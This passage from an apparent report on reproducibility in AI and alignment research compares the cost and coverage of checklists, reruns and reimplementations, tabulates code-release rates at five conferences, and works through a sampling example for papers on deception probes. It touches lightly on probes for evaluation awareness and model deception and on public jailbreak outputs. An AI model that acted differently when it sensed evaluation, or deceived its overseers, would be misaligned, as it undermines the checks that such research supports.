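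Radiomics is a closer parallel, because many of its features are defined by convention. For example, researchers can agree on whether to subtract 3 from kurtosis and check that their software follows the rule. Alignment researchers could likewise agree on one prompt pair and one pipeline as a standard probe for evaluation awareness, which would make papers that used it comparable. But the probe could still respond to the format of the text, as Noël's word-count classifier did, and every team would then reproduce the same misleading score.

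## Cost and coverage of the methods

A standard probe could help only with future papers. For existing papers, researchers have only what the authors published. The methods they can use depend on cost and coverage, which is the share of papers a method can be applied to.

### What each method costs

Reading papers takes little effort, particularly when a language model does it. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for seven kinds of information, such as software versions and data splits, in 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. It budgeted about 13,000 tokens of input per paper.

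Running code takes far more time. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), Chu, Shen and colleagues tested the code of safety benchmarks for language models. Two researchers independently tried each repository and gave up if it still didn't run after four hours. This took more than 220 person-hours for 27 repositories, about eight hours each, and tested only whether the example scripts ran, not whether they produced the published numbers. Gundersen and colleagues allowed 40 hours per paper for a full reproduction attempt. AI agents can be cheaper when the materials are good. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reanalysed ten empirical papers at a median cost of $56 each, but all ten came with working replication materials.

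Some checks can take almost no computation when outputs are saved. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) comes with a record of whether each model answered each question correctly under 26 configurations, from which anyone can recompute every number in the paper in about ten seconds on an ordinary processor. Few authors release such records. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found no comparable per-question outputs in the 16 earlier sources it checked.

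| Method | Who pays | Rough cost per paper | What must be public | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Authors, and reviewers who read the answers | Authors' time: no figure. Machine reading: about 13,000 tokens | The paper or the answers | Missing information | False answers, and different values behind the same "yes" |
| Configuration record | Authors, or developers who automate it | No figure; probably minutes once software writes it | The record | Different values, field by field | Choices that have no field |
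| Shared library | Maintainers | No figure | Code, library version and loading options | Common tooling and defaults | Choices made outside the library, and bugs that all users share |
| Code comparison | The people checking | No figure for hours | Code, plus the paper or a second program | Differences between programs, or between a program and its paper | Whether a difference changes the result |
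| Rerun | The people checking, plus computing | About 8 hours just to test whether code runs; up to 40 for a full attempt; $28 to $96 for agents with good materials | Code, data and any model it uses | Missing files, and numbers that the code doesn't produce | Bugs and undisclosed choices that the rerun repeats |
| Reimplementation | The people checking, plus computing | Up to 40 hours, sometimes without a result | A full description, the data and the model | Gaps in the description that change the result | The cause of a mismatch, and gaps that make no difference |

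Authors fill in checklists and records once, while they still know what they ran. It takes an author a minute to write down how a probe pooled its tokens, but a reader who needs that detail later may spend hours trying to work it out and may never find out.

### How many papers release code

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, counted the papers with code at two computer-vision conferences (CVPR and ICCV) and three machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to find the likely code link in each accepted paper, downloaded the repository, and had the model check whether it contained training or test code. The percentages below are their counts divided by the number of papers they downloaded.

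| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| ICCV (every two years) | 42% | – | 48% | – | 41% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| ICML | 31% | 40% | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 38% | 46% | 51% | 49% |

The counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues show a large drop in 2025 only at ICCV, and none at ICLR or ICML, although the researchers describe a marked decline at all five conferences. Training code on its own did become less common at all five, falling from 47% of papers to 36% at NeurIPS.

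Even these drops may be partly due to timing, since authors sometimes add code after publication (*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection*, 2025) and the 2025 papers had had the least time. The NeurIPS figure is also uncertain because, although the model found a likely code link in 96% of the 2025 papers, about two-fifths of those links didn't lead to a repository the team could download. The checklist in each NeurIPS paper links to the conference's code policy, and the model may sometimes have picked that link instead of the one to the paper's code.

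Estimates of how many papers share code depend heavily on the counting method. *Paper2Code* (2025) searched only abstracts and found code for 19.5% of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024. Counts by Hicsonmez and colleagues give 49% for the same conferences and year. Coakley and colleagues report 69% for 2024, up from 13% in 2014, but they counted any paper that mentioned a link to its code, without opening the link. They also left out theoretical papers and covered a slightly different set of conferences.

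Available code is not always usable. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI can reproduce papers, warns agents in its instructions that released code may lack the configuration, script or trained model needed for a particular result.

### Alignment papers and closed models

There seems to be no count of code availability for alignment research as a whole. The closest is from Chu and colleagues, who surveyed papers from late 2022 to late 2024 on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hallucination. They found accessible repositories for 87% of 31 benchmark papers and 44% of 382 other papers. The gap may be partly because other researchers can hardly use a benchmark without its files. Similarly, NeurIPS doesn't normally reject papers for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with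 a new benchmark, according to the guidelines reprinted in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026).

Only 39% of the benchmark papers had code that ran without changes. The most common problems were mismatched library versions and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Each user has to fix these problems separately, so scores reported in two papers for the same benchmark may come from different code.

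The available audits of interpretability research mostly cover things other than implementation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), two people looked for stated assumptions in the abstracts of 30 papers and did not count code.

There also seems to be no count for research by frontier laboratories on their own closed models. Released code would help less there, because a probe needs the model's activations and an outsider couldn't run even the complete script without access to the weights. Outsiders also can't confirm that the released code is what the company runs. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes this problem for the social network X and notes that large platforms routinely leave out the configurations and dependencies that determine how their systems behave. Outsiders can still compare published descriptions and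 any saved outputs, but they need the company's cooperation for a rerun.

### What missing code does to an estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 300 papers on deception probes agree with a reference configuration, to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a very large body of papers, the sample would need to be

n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96

Here 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the share that requires the largest sample. With only 300 papers in total, a smaller sample is enough:

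n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/300) = 73

On an optimistic reading of the ICCV 2025 figure, 41% of the papers would have usable code, so the researcher could check about 30 of the 73. If 20 of those agree with the reference, the result for the whole sample still depends on the other 43, which the researcher cannot check.

| Assumption about the 43 papers | Papers that agree | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
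| None agree | 20 of 73 | 27% |
| They agree as often as the others | 49 of 73 | 67% |
| All agree | 63 of 73 | 86% |

The range from 27% to 86% doesn't include sampling error. Including it, the range for all 300 papers is about 18% to 93%, much wider than the planned margin of 10 points either way.

A larger sample would barely narrow the range. If the researcher examined all 300 papers and found the same proportions, 123 would have usable code and 82 of those would agree, which again gives 27% to 86%. The range is 59 points wide because 59% of the papers have no usable code.

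Code is probably not missing at random, so the middle row is probably not a fair estimate. Hicsonmez and colleagues list three common explanations for missing code: the authors had no time to tidy it, the person who wrote it left, or the company didn't want to release it. All three seem more likely for a large custom program than for a short script that calls a standard library. The short script is also more likely to match the reference configuration, so 67% is probably too high. Some authors may also hold back code because it contains steps that the paper doesn't mention.

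Company involvement may matter less than one would expect, at least at conferences. Coakley and colleagues compared papers with at least one industry author to purely academic papers, separately for each kind of information, conference and year. The industry papers did better in 200 comparisons and the academic papers in 177, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison can't cover research that companies never submit to a conference.

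Pursuing a few of the missing papers would be better than enlarging the sample. The researcher could choose 15 of the 43 at random and ask the authors for their settings until all answer. If 6 of the 15 agreed with the reference, the estimate would be 51%, with a range of roughly 35% to 67%. Getting all 15 answers would be hard, since only about half of the authors replied when Raff emailed them. Reimplementing the papers wouldn't solve this, because new code doesn't show what the original authors ran.

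### Checking results without the full code

Hicsonmez and colleagues think conferences are unlikely to require code, so they propose asking for evidence that is easier to share. Authors would first have to submit the logs of their main experiments, which include the training settings, the loss over time and the final scores. Reviewers would check the logs against the paper. Once this practice was established, authors would also submit the model's predictions and the script that scores them, and one reviewer would run the script. The conference would publish the outcome of both checks.

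The main argument for requiring logs is that many authors could provide them, since logs rarely raise privacy or licensing problems and most research software already produces them. A company that won't release its training code might still be able to use logs to show that its reported scores follow from its model's outputs. Authors could ask for an exemption, for example if their data was private, but would have to justify it.

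The checks would only partly help to compare implementations. For a deception probe, the predictions would be one score per text, and the script would show whether the authors calculated AUROC or accuracy. But the script starts from scores that already depend on the choice of prompts, layer and token pooling, so it can't show what those choices were. The logs could, but the fields that Hicsonmez and colleagues list are for training runs and don't include these choices.

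Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest authors can forge logs and predictions, and that AI makes this easy. They argue that the files are still useful because honest authors would catch some of their own mistakes while preparing them, and an author caught with a forged file could hardly blame carelessness.

Safety researchers also have a reason to keep some outputs private. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses from successful jailbreaks in the public files of one widely cited benchmark. Researchers could show such outputs to reviewers without publishing them.

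### Who would do the work

Conferences have the most influence over authors, but their reviewers are already busy. As area chairs overseeing reviews at recent vision conferences, Hicsonmez and colleagues handled 74 submissions, 16 of which included code. Two of the 48 reviews of those 16 submissions mentioned the code, and only to say that the reviewers appreciated the effort.

Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that their scoring check is small enough to be practical. In a trial, five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes to check a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour to check a longer one. If each paper has five reviewers and each reviewer has five papers, checking each paper once requires one check per reviewer. But a trial with five people and two scripts is little evidence for a whole conference, and the authors' preparation time also needs to be measured.

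At the five conferences, papers with code had on average more than twice as many citations as papers without. Some people think this reward makes a rule unnecessary, but Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that if it were enough, code sharing would not have stalled at around half of papers or fewer. The citation gap may also have other causes, since well-known authors might both attract more citations and share more code. Weak rules may not do much either, as Coakley and colleagues found no sign that checklists had sped up the improvement in documentation.

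Journals and conferences can also check reproducibility separately from ordinary review. The pattern-recognition conference ICPR has special reviewers who award a reproducibility badge to accepted papers. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* publishes reports by researchers who reproduced its earlier papers. This spares ordinary reviewers the extra work, but when the check comes after acceptance, a paper that fails it has already been accepted.

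Lan and colleagues propose a platform where the interpretability community would do much of the checking and reviewing would continue after publication. Researchers could post results too small for a paper, such as a failed reproduction or an extra test, together with the code. Others could question a single plot or metric, or continue an abandoned experiment. Much of this discussion now takes place on forums, Discord and Twitter, where it is hard to find and may disappear. The platform would also store results in a structured form, so that users could search for particular experiments and much more easily compare their settings field by field across studies.

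Lan and colleagues acknowledge that such a platform would need people willing to do work that earns little prestige. They suggest public profiles that list each person's reviews, reproductions and corrections, which could count in job applications much as a GitHub profile does. This would work only if employers cared about the profiles. The platform has no users yet, and they hope to test the idea with surveys and workshops.

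Other critics worry that interpretability is too young for standards, or that standards would discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, and that general methods such as activation patching will probably last even as particular tools change. Their reply is strongest for disclosure, because researchers who must name their metric can still choose any metric, while requiring everyone to use the same one could hold back better ones.

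Volunteers will tend to check the papers that interest them, which won't produce a representative sample, so someone would probably have to pay for one. If each of the 73 papers in the sampling example took 40 hours, the work would take 2,920 hours, or about a year and a half for one full-time researcher. A funder could support a group that already does replications, such as Second Look Research, which Lan and colleagues mention for its work on interpretability and AI safety. Funders could also require grant holders to publish a configuration record, though this wouldn't bind companies that pay for their own research.

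A more ambitious project for a funder would be a secure server that runs private code and publishes only a report. Hicsonmez and colleagues think one is unlikely soon because it would be expensive and complicated to run. The server could extend reruns to closed models without publishing their weights, if the companies agreed to upload them.
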